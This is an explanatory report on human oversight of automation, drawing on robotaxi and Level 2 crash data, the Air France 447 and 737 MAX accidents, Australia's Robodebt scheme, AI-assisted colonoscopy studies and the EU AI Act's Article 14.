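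Almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, usually with the Waymo in front. But IIHS found that Waymo's cars are rear-ended 40 percent less often than human-driven cars, which is evidence against the suspicion that they get hit because they brake unexpectedly. They also rear-end other vehicles 91 percent less often.

A robotaxi with a low overall crash rate can still have serious weaknesses in rare situations. Suppose a hypothetical robotaxi has 0.6 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary driving, but 70 per million in a rare situation that makes up a thousandth of its mileage. Its overall rate is 0.67 (0.999 × 0.6 + 0.001 × 70), the same as Waymo's. If human drivers have a rate of 3.77 in both conditions, the robotaxi has 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile overall, but almost 19 times as many in the rare situation.

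Many failures never appear in injury statistics. Waymo's cars, for example, passed stopped school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes without hurting anyone. A company can have an excellent injury rate without fixing such problems, and fixing them may not change the rate much. Regulators therefore need to count these incidents and how often cars handled the same situations properly.

### Whether Level 2 prevents crashes

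The results for driverless cars don't apply to Level 2, which still needs an attentive driver. In 2024, IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes in Nissan and BMW cars, whereas features like automatic emergency braking do prevent them. Cars with Level 2 systems usually have emergency braking too, so a simple comparison with older cars would make crashes prevented by the braking look like crashes prevented by the automation.

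Comparing crashes per mile with a Level 2 system on and off is also misleading. People use these systems mainly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, so the system would look safer even if it had no effect on safety.

The federal crash reports can mislead in the other direction. By one count, Tesla filed 2,439 reports of Level 2 crashes, about 85 percent of the total. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes Tesla's large share to the size of its fleet. Another major reason is that Tesla's cars automatically send the company data after many crashes. A company whose cars don't do this may hear of a crash only if a customer complains or sues, and may never learn that the automation was on. A manufacturer with few reports may therefore have safer cars, fewer cars or less information. The reports are still useful for learning how crashes happen, as NHTSA's review of 956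 Autopilot crashes showed.

### Gaps in the Standing General Order

NHTSA designed its crash-reporting order mainly to find defects, and it doesn't require companies to report the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The number of reports is also a poor measure of the number of crashes, because companies file updates and more than one company may report the same event. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then excluded a quarter of those because no real crash had occurred, the automation was off or the car was not on a public road.

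The coded fields have problems too. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who selects "none" to find driverless crashes will get almost only Waymo's. Towing is a poor measure of severity because companies often tow a car that can't resume driving by itself, even after a minor collision. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

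Companies also write the accounts of their own crashes. In 46 percent of the crashes where the form named a police agency, the written account did not mention the police, and Jang's model classified the crash as not worth reporting to them based on that account. The wording may affect who seems responsible. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified this from the written account in only 7.

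The public often can't read the account of a crash. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold it as confidential business information, along with the software version and whether the car was within its operational design domain. Tesla has routinely done this for crashes involving its Level 2 systems. Researchers then can't tell whether the car missed a hazard, whether the driver had time to respond, or whether an update had already addressed the fault.

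An amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025, changed which crashes companies must report. They no longer have to report every minor contact involving a driverless car, or a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle was towed. The new thresholds are closer to those for human drivers, which should make future comparisons easier. But counts from before and after the change aren't directly comparable, because the number of reports would have fallen in mid-2025 even if the cars had crashed just as often. The amended form also dropped the zip code until NHTSA restored it that September.

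IIHS thinks the current system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Its researchers had to read hundreds of accounts themselves and agree on each one, which they say won't be sustainable as fleets grow. Requiring every company to report its driverless mileage by place and road type would probably help most, because researchers could then compare companies other than Waymo with human drivers.

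## Aircraft: Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike most Level 2 drivers, airline pilots are selected, trained and paid to supervise automation, and they practise for its failures in simulators. If better supervisors were enough to solve the problem, we should see it solved in the cockpit.

Pilots usually cope when automation fails, but in three crashes trained crews lost control in two opposite ways. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected without warning, and the pilots stalled a flyable aircraft, which fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

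### Four and a half minutes over the Atlantic

The BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed flight 447 from recorders that took 23 months to recover. On the night of June 1, 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had just left two co-pilots in charge while he rested, and the less experienced one was flying. Ice crystals then blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the computers disconnected the autopilot and the automatic thrust.

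| Minutes and seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The flying pilot takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up. |
| 0:11 | The other pilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
| 0:31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again. The aircraft has climbed to about 37,000 feet. |
| 0:46 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The flying pilot selects full thrust and pulls up again. |
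| About 1:00 | All three speed displays agree again. The aircraft then peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. Seconds later, at about 35,000 feet, the stall warning stops. |
| About 2:10 | The flying pilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again. |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea, nose up, falling at almost 11,000 feet per minute. |

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. It then loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. An A330's computers normally turn stick movements into movements of the aircraft under a set of rules called "normal law", which prevents a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back. When the computers rejected the speed data, they switched to "alternate law", which in this case gave no protection against a stall.

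The change to alternate law also made the aircraft roll more directly in response to the stick, and the flying pilot overcorrected from side to side. Pitch control felt much as before. On an older design, a pilot usually has to pull harder and harder to slow the aircraft into a stall, but an A330 in alternate law doesn't require this increasing force, so the pilot lost a physical warning. The automatic trim also moved the horizontal tail surface from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up over about a minute, and it stayed there until the end of the flight.

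The stall warning then became misleading. The computers treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, and the warning did not sound without a valid angle. Once the aircraft was deeply stalled, it met the air at such a steep angle that the measured speeds fell below that limit, and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up again, which silenced it.

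### What the crew could not work out

The pilots noticed within seconds that they had lost their speed readings. They do not seem to have realized that almost nothing else was wrong, or that the readings would return in about a minute. Setting a known pitch and thrust would have kept the aircraft safe until then.

The computers had detected the conflicting speeds, but the central warning screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The pilots got no message that their airspeed was unreliable. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led them to think the danger was flying too fast. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. Guidance bars on the pilots' displays disappeared and came back, at times indicating that the pilot should raise the nose.

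The flying pilot later said "I have the impression we have speed" and reduced thrust. He may have mistaken the shaking of the stall for a sign of excessive speed. He may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall. These explanations are inferences from the pilots' recorded words and actions, and the BEA could not establish why he kept pulling up.

The other pilot told the pilot flying to descend but gave no target, and could not easily see what he was doing with his sidestick. The captain returned to a falling aircraft without having seen how it got there. Despite his nearly 11,000 flying hours, he had to work out the situation from its latest state, like a remote helper who joins a stopped robotaxi. He also had to do this with two alarms sounding.

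Other crews had earlier made some of the same mistakes when they lost their airspeed readings at cruise altitude. None used the emergency manoeuvre for that failure, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. They survived because they stayed close to their flight path, whereas Flight 447's long climb made the failure fatal.

### What training had left out

All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous season. But the exercise took place at low altitude and produced none of the many messages they received over the Atlantic. The co-pilots had never practised the procedure, or any manual flying, at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is narrow and large stick movements are much more dangerous.

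Their stall training had also been at low altitude. They knew the warning was coming and had prepared their response, so the exercise taught them little about recognizing a stall when they didn't expect one. The training met the regulations. The BEA recommended that pilots regularly practice handling stalls at high altitude, and that training include surprise.

Air France began replacing the probes on May 30, two days before the crash, and finished the fleet by June 11. That summer it also gave its pilots an extra simulator session on high-altitude flight in alternate law and approaches to a stall.

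### The French criminal case

French courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France committed a crime. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, another court sent it to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the trial court found imprudent errors but no certain causal link to the crash. On May 21, 2026, the appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

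*Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) lists the faults the court found with Airbus and Air France. Airbus had not provided a message explaining the failure, introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident, or properly informed airlines about the risk. Air France had trained its pilots inadequately and had failed to learn from its crews' repeated encounters with iced probes in 2008 and 2009. The court rejected Airbus's argument that only the pilots' mistakes had caused the crash. In Tempe, prosecutors charged only the person at the wheel.

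The court also held that Airbus should have classified the loss of airspeed as "hazardous" instead of "major", which could have led regulators to require better training or ground the aircraft. This finding is more debatable, because test pilots from EASA, the European aviation regulator, tried the failure again in a simulator after the crash and confirmed the "major" rating. But the rating depends on how a surprised crew will respond, and pilots who know what is about to fail are a poor guide to that.

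In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to France's highest court for such cases and pointed out that prosecutors had argued against a conviction at the original trial. Air France also said it would appeal. The court does not appear to have ruled as of December 2026, so the convictions are not final.

### How MCAS took control on the 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to improve the plane's handling at high angles of attack. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up. It moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, which strongly affects whether the nose rises or falls.

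The original design worked as follows:

1. The software read the angle of attack from one sensor, although the aircraft had two.
2. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down, for up to about ten seconds.
3. The pilot could stop and reverse this with the electric trim switches on the control column.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS could activate again if the reading was still too high.

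MCAS would stop once the nose came down and a working sensor's reading fell, but it kept activating if the sensor was stuck at a high reading. Pulling back on the column did not stop it. On earlier 737s, that movement cut off automatic trim that was pushing the nose down, so an experienced 737 pilot had reason to expect the same on the MAX.

Pilots could disable the electric trim, and MCAS with it, using two cutout switches. The switches were part of an existing procedure for a "runaway stabilizer", but Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual and pilot training, so pilots had to recognize the fault from its effects. A classic runaway moves the stabilizer continuously, whereas MCAS stopped and started, and the 737 also trims itself at times in normal flight.

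### Lion Air 610 and the flight before it

On October 28, 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not detect the error. On that night's flight to Jakarta, the captain's column shook throughout, falsely warning of a stall, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew used the cutout switches and landed safely.

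They reported some of the faults but did not mention the shaking column or the switches. Another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning. The column began to shake as the aircraft lifted off, and the displays showed warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides differed. The captain asked the first officer to carry out the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed and got no response. Air traffic controllers also kept contacting the crew.

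After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS activated. The captain countered it more than 20 times with his trim switches. He then handed control to the first officer, whose shorter trim inputs did not fully reverse each MCAS movement. Neither pilot identified a runaway stabilizer. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). The official report named nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019). Indonesian investigators told the victims' families that MCAS relied too heavily on a single sensor (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019).

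The Denpasar flight is good evidence that a crew could survive this failure without having heard of MCAS, but weaker evidence that Boeing could count on crews to do so. The next crew faced the same faults and did not solve them in the several minutes they had.

### Ethiopian 302 and the trim wheel

By the next crash, pilots knew about MCAS. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators had ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions for countering it, but had not required formal training.

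On March 10, 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew used the cutout switches. That stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim, so they had to move the stabilizer back by turning a wheel in the cockpit by hand.

The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the trim wheel easily. Air pressed on the stabilizer, and the pilots' pull on the column increased the load the wheel had to overcome. Aerodynamic force rises with the square of speed, so it is about 1.85 times as great at 340 knots, the 737's normal speed limit, as at 250. Pilots can reduce the load by briefly easing off the column, but this lets the nose drop, which is frightening near the ground.

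The crew could not turn the wheel far enough. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS activated again. The aircraft dived into the ground about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

Investigators disagree about how responsible the Ethiopian Airlines crew was. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), Ethiopia's final report blamed only Boeing and called the dive "unrecoverable". The NTSB objected that the report had ignored evidence that a bird probably broke the sensor, and that airlines had received information about MCAS four months earlier. It also thought that a crew who followed the existing procedures properly could have recovered. BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* also lists inappropriate crew actions alongside the damaged sensor and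 MCAS.

The NTSB is probably right that reducing thrust early would have made recovery much easier. But in 2019 the agency had found that when Boeing tested pilots' responses to MCAS, it did not simulate the other alarms a failed sensor would set off. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", the same category Airbus used for lost airspeed. Both ratings assumed the pilots would quickly recognize the failure and respond correctly.

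### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. Boeing says the redesigned MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter with the column. Before the MAX returned to service, US regulators also required its pilots to train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had originally avoided.

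The limit on MCAS's power seems to be the most valuable change, because it helps even if the pilots never work out what is happening. MCAS stays off if the sensors disagree, which is acceptable because the aircraft rarely needs it.

Air France 447 shows what can happen when pilots lose much more than that. Its computers compared several speed sources, found that they disagreed, and disconnected the autopilot. This was a reasonable response to bad data, but it gave two surprised pilots control of the whole aircraft all at once. The original MCAS on the 737 MAX made no such comparison and kept acting on a false reading. Designers who fix the MCAS problem by making automation switch off more readily may therefore create the Air France problem, unless pilots lose only a little help at a time and the aircraft shows them what they have lost.

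Stall warnings also make training harder, because pilots can't be taught always to trust them. The Air France pilots needed to believe theirs, while the Lion Air captain's was false from take-off. A better rule is to check the warning against pitch, thrust and the other pilot's instruments, but that takes practice and spare attention.

### How much manual skill pilots lose

A pilot can log many hours while flying little by hand. In the six months before the crash, the pilot flying Air France 447 logged 368 hours but only 16 landings. His colleague made nine landings in 204 hours, and had flown the outward leg to Rio partly to keep his qualification current. The landings gave neither of them practice at flying by hand at high altitude. An internal Air France review also found that some long-haul pilots, and some who had come straight from basic training, had poor handling skills, though the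 BEA does not say how many.

Experiments suggest that pilots retain the skill of moving the controls better than the thinking that goes with it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their control of the aircraft and scanning of the instruments were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments. But an earlier simulator study of 66 professional pilots (Ebbatson and colleagues, 2010) found that recent practice in flying by hand affected performance.

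These results partly support Bainbridge's warning that operators lose the skills they need to take over. They also fit Air France 447, where the pilots' failure to understand the situation did at least as much harm as their clumsy handling. But neither experiment reproduced the shock of a real emergency, and 16 pilots is a small sample.

Regulators have since required more training. A US rule of 2013 gave airlines until March 2019 to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed. Since 2016, European airlines have had to train pilots to prevent and recover from similar upsets. These rules address the gaps that the Air France crash exposed, but they do not set a minimum amount of hand-flying on passenger flights. US regulators encourage hand-flying but leave it largely to airlines.

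### What carries over to cars

Pilots of cruising aircraft have far more time and space than drivers. Air France's pilots had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning and more than four minutes before impact. The Level 2 driver in San Antonio had about 12 seconds from when the stopped Honda came into view. Controllers keep aircraft miles apart, so a pilot can usually spend half a minute reading instruments without a collision, while a driver in traffic cannot look away for that long.

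A driver usually has an easier problem than the Air France pilots had. Someone who looks up and sees a stopped car knows what is wrong and can brake. The pilots were in cloud at night, relying on instruments that contradicted each other, and they could not stop the aircraft while they worked out what was wrong. The crash is therefore a poor guide to how many seconds a driver needs to take over. It is better evidence that a quick takeover can be a bad one, since the flying pilot took the controls almost at once. Experiments on takeovers in cars support the same conclusion.

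Training is the hardest part of aviation safety to transfer to cars. After a crash, airlines can retrain every pilot in a simulator, and regulators can ground any pilot who hasn't been retrained. A carmaker can send its owners a message, but they may not read it. If professionals with regular training and a colleague beside them can misunderstand their automation, designers should expect less from a driver who has neither. But the comparison is fair only if the driver's task is also simpler, and at Level 2 it often is.

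The design lessons apply more directly to cars. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, just as Ford did not tell drivers in its manual that, above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control would not respond to stationary vehicles. Carmakers can disclose such limits without training anyone. They can also make sure that a warning keeps sounding when the danger gets worse, and that drivers can still override the car in the usual way when a sensor fails.

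## Benefits offices and hospitals: when human checks weaken

Lack of time does not seem to be the main reason people lose control of automated systems. Drivers and pilots may have only seconds or minutes to correct a machine, while an official can take days to review a benefits file, and a doctor examining a patient's bowel can stop and look again. Yet in Australia, an automated system claimed unlawful debts from about 433,000 people over four years. In Poland, doctors found fewer growths in examinations without AI after their hospitals began using it.

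### How Robodebt turned correct payments into debts

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, the benefits agency. From 2015 to 2019 the government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to look for people who had reported too little.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, investigated the scheme and described the method in its overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The software took the pay that an employer had reported to the tax office and divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. If the fortnightly average was high enough to reduce the person's benefit, the software classed this as an overpayment by Centrelink.

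Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses their job and claims benefits for the second half. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and assumes they earned A$1,000 every fortnight. To see what this does, take an invented benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100:

| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
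|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings the software assumes | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit the software would allow | None claimed | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed debt comes to A$5,850, and the scheme could add a 10 percent penalty, even though the person reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

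This happened to Deanna Amato, who had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit. The software spread her wages over the whole year. Her court case later forced the government to admit that the method was unlawful.

Averaging gives the right answer only if earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analyzed government data for the royal commission and summarized the results in an article republished by Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with about 5 percent on the main unemployment benefit and 5 to 10 percent on parenting payments. Some people with unstable incomes had been overpaid, but averaging could not show who they were or how much they owed.

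### The checks that Robodebt removed

The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared its records with tax data for years and had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the mismatch, they required the employer to provide more detailed pay records.

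Under Robodebt, a mismatch became a debt unless the recipient could explain it. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) note in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that this reversed the burden of proof. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. The paper also quotes the royal commission's finding that, during the online phase, there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them.

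Only the recipient was left to catch an error, and recipients had none of an officer's powers to demand records. The department asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. Some letters went to old addresses. The department also deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

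Even responding could make things worse, because someone who logged on and confirmed that the annual pay figure was correct, as it often was, got no warning that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

The department could have predicted much of this. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. It also ran a manual version that year, but having staff carry out the process did not help much, since they still had to rely on the tax office figures to raise a debt when nobody replied.

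### Five years of warnings

The government had plenty of time to find the error, and lawyers pointed it out before the scheme began:

| Date | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with it. | A February 2015 briefing told ministers that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no new law was needed. |
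| Early 2017 | News reports and welfare groups described obviously wrong debts, and the Ombudsman investigated. | Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new opinion supporting averaging and a false explanation of why the 2014 advice no longer applied. |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible. | The department never had the advice finalized and did not act on it. |
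| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no basis in law for a debt claimed from a woman who was challenging it in court. | Human Services recalculated her debt as zero and sought another opinion. |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt. | The minister announced the end of the practice in November. |

Members of an appeals tribunal also spotted the problem and cancelled a number of individual debts, because an average was not evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department complied with each decision but kept averaging everyone else's income. The decisions were unpublished, which made them easier to ignore. The tribunal members had the time and legal authority to correct individual debts, but they could not change the rule that produced them.

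In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials, Mark Withnell of Human Services and Serena Wilson of Social Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The agency did not refer either for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. It cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet (SBS, *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*). The royal commission had criticized Morrison for not asking why a new law was no longer needed.

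The officials had been told about the error and expected large savings from the scheme, so this could be seen as a case of misconduct, rather than of people who stopped paying attention, as the Autopilot drivers did, or trusted a computer's output over their own judgement. But the software still mattered, because automation made the consequences much worse. When officers had to investigate each case, their working hours limited how many bad debts a bad rule could produce, and they had a chance to notice that the answers made no sense.

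The Federal Court approved a new settlement in June 2026. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.763 billion, of which the government had collected about A$751 million and has since repaid it. The settlement adds A$475 million in compensation to A$112 million from 2021. It covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. The parties also settled the claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully, so no court tried it.

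Ministers had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

### Polish doctors before and after AI

By contrast, when hospitals use AI in colonoscopy, the doctor stays in charge throughout. The doctor guides a camera through the bowel, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI draws a box on the video around anything that looks like a growth. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

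AI can raise the adenoma detection rate. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1 percent of patients examined with AI and 46.6 percent of those examined without it.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of these procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the drop was real and AI caused it, the doctors missed adenomas in about one additional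 patient in every 17 they examined without AI.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The review mentions wider trends over time, the season and the mix of patients. The mix seems especially important because, once AI was available, doctors may have used it for the patients most likely to have adenomas. That would lower the detection rate among the rest even if the doctors were as skilled as ever. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

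### A trial in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for a similar decline in Norway and did not find one. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

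| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using it than before they started. The result for experienced doctors does not rule out a modest decline, and the trial would have missed any loss of skill in finding smaller polyps.

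This was not a direct replication, because the Polish doctors were using AI for some patients and not others in the same months, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once AI is gone, which would make it more like a habit than a lost skill. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was on. A doctor who switches back and forth may keep looking that way when it is off. Airline pilots' manual skills also proved fairly durable in one simulator study.

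Other studies are somewhat reassuring. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, described by Pedersen and colleagues, found no decline in unassisted detection after AI was introduced, though doctors may have improved over that time anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of six doctors, found that training with AI improved later performance. The Polish result is a reason to keep measuring how well doctors do without AI, but it is weak evidence that AI permanently erodes their skills.

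Even a real decline might be worth accepting. If AI raised detection by 12.5 percentage points when it was on, as in Denmark, and lowered it by 6 points when it was off, as in Poland, a hospital would find more adenomas overall if it used AI in at least a third of colonoscopies. This calculation is very rough because it combines results from two countries, and AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors at all. But it suggests that alternating between working with and without AI is the worst arrangement for keeping doctors alert, and that a hospital needs a plan for days when the AI fails.

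### Green's case against human oversight rules

After a failure like Robodebt, people often propose requiring a person to approve every automated decision. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues against relying on such approval in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that called for human oversight.

His first objection is that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. They often defer to wrong advice (automation bias), and when they overrule an algorithm, they are often wrong to do so. His second objection is that if oversight doesn't work, a rule requiring it makes a flawed system look safe, so an agency can adopt software that it would otherwise have had trouble defending. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the employee who approved the decision.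 The rule, though meant to protect the public, creates another of Elish's moral crumple zones.

Robodebt shows how this could happen. If the department had hired staff to approve all 20,000 notifications a week, at five minutes each, it would have needed about 44 full-time employees. They could have confirmed that A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000 and that the person had reported less, and they would have approved almost every file. To discover that the person had worked for only half the year, they would have had to contact the employer. If that took three hours per case, the department would have needed nearly 1,600 employees, and much of the expected saving would have disappeared. An agency that automates to save money therefore has a strong incentive to choose the five-minute check and describe it as human oversight.

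Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that their proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to challenge them and release the rules for independent experts to examine. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. Publishing the averaging rule would probably have exposed Robodebt quickly, since anyone who had done casual work could have seen the problem. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle, but promised only to consider a new legal framework and an auditing body.

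### Recent experiments on automation bias

Two experiments published in 2025 support Green's first objection. Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for those who got unaltered suggestions. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

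The comparison somewhat overstates the harm, because the other group had good suggestions on every case and part of the gap comes from that help. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects. Still, the doctors had more than ten minutes per case and could consult other sources, so they were not rushed the way a driver is.

In a larger experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Participants were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one that didn't. This may be due less to inattention than to reviewing cases one at a time. A single rejection can look reasonable, and the discrimination shows up only when someone compares hundreds of decisions.

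### When human checks do work

The best reply to Green is that people sometimes do catch errors in real work, especially when they know things the software doesn't. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software gave each call a risk score. A technical fault had made it miscalculate some scores. The call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They did not depend on the score alone, because they had spoken to the caller and could look at the family's records.

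Robodebt also supports this reply. The compliance officers who did the old reviews oversaw a data-matching program, and they prevented many errors of the kind that followed when the department removed them. Green's argument does not show that agencies might as well leave people out.

Green's argument seems right when officials only approve the software's results, but much weaker when they can investigate cases themselves. A person who has only the software's inputs can do little more than repeat its calculation. Someone who can get new evidence, has time to use it and can reject the result without being penalized is a real check, but an expensive one. Agencies could test which kind of check they have. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into screeners' X-rays to keep the screeners alert and measure how many fakes they catch. A benefits office could likewise put known errors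 in its officers' files. If the officers caught only one in ten, the agency could no longer present their approval as a safeguard.

### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, and many medical devices that contain AI. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under a separate article, organizations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

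The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law exempts police and border authorities in some cases.

Whether Article 14 escapes Green's criticism depends on how regulators interpret "effectively". If a company can comply by adding an override button and a warning about automation bias, the article will probably achieve little, since 20 hours of training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from that bias. If regulators ask for evidence that overseers catch errors, the article could come close to what Green proposes.

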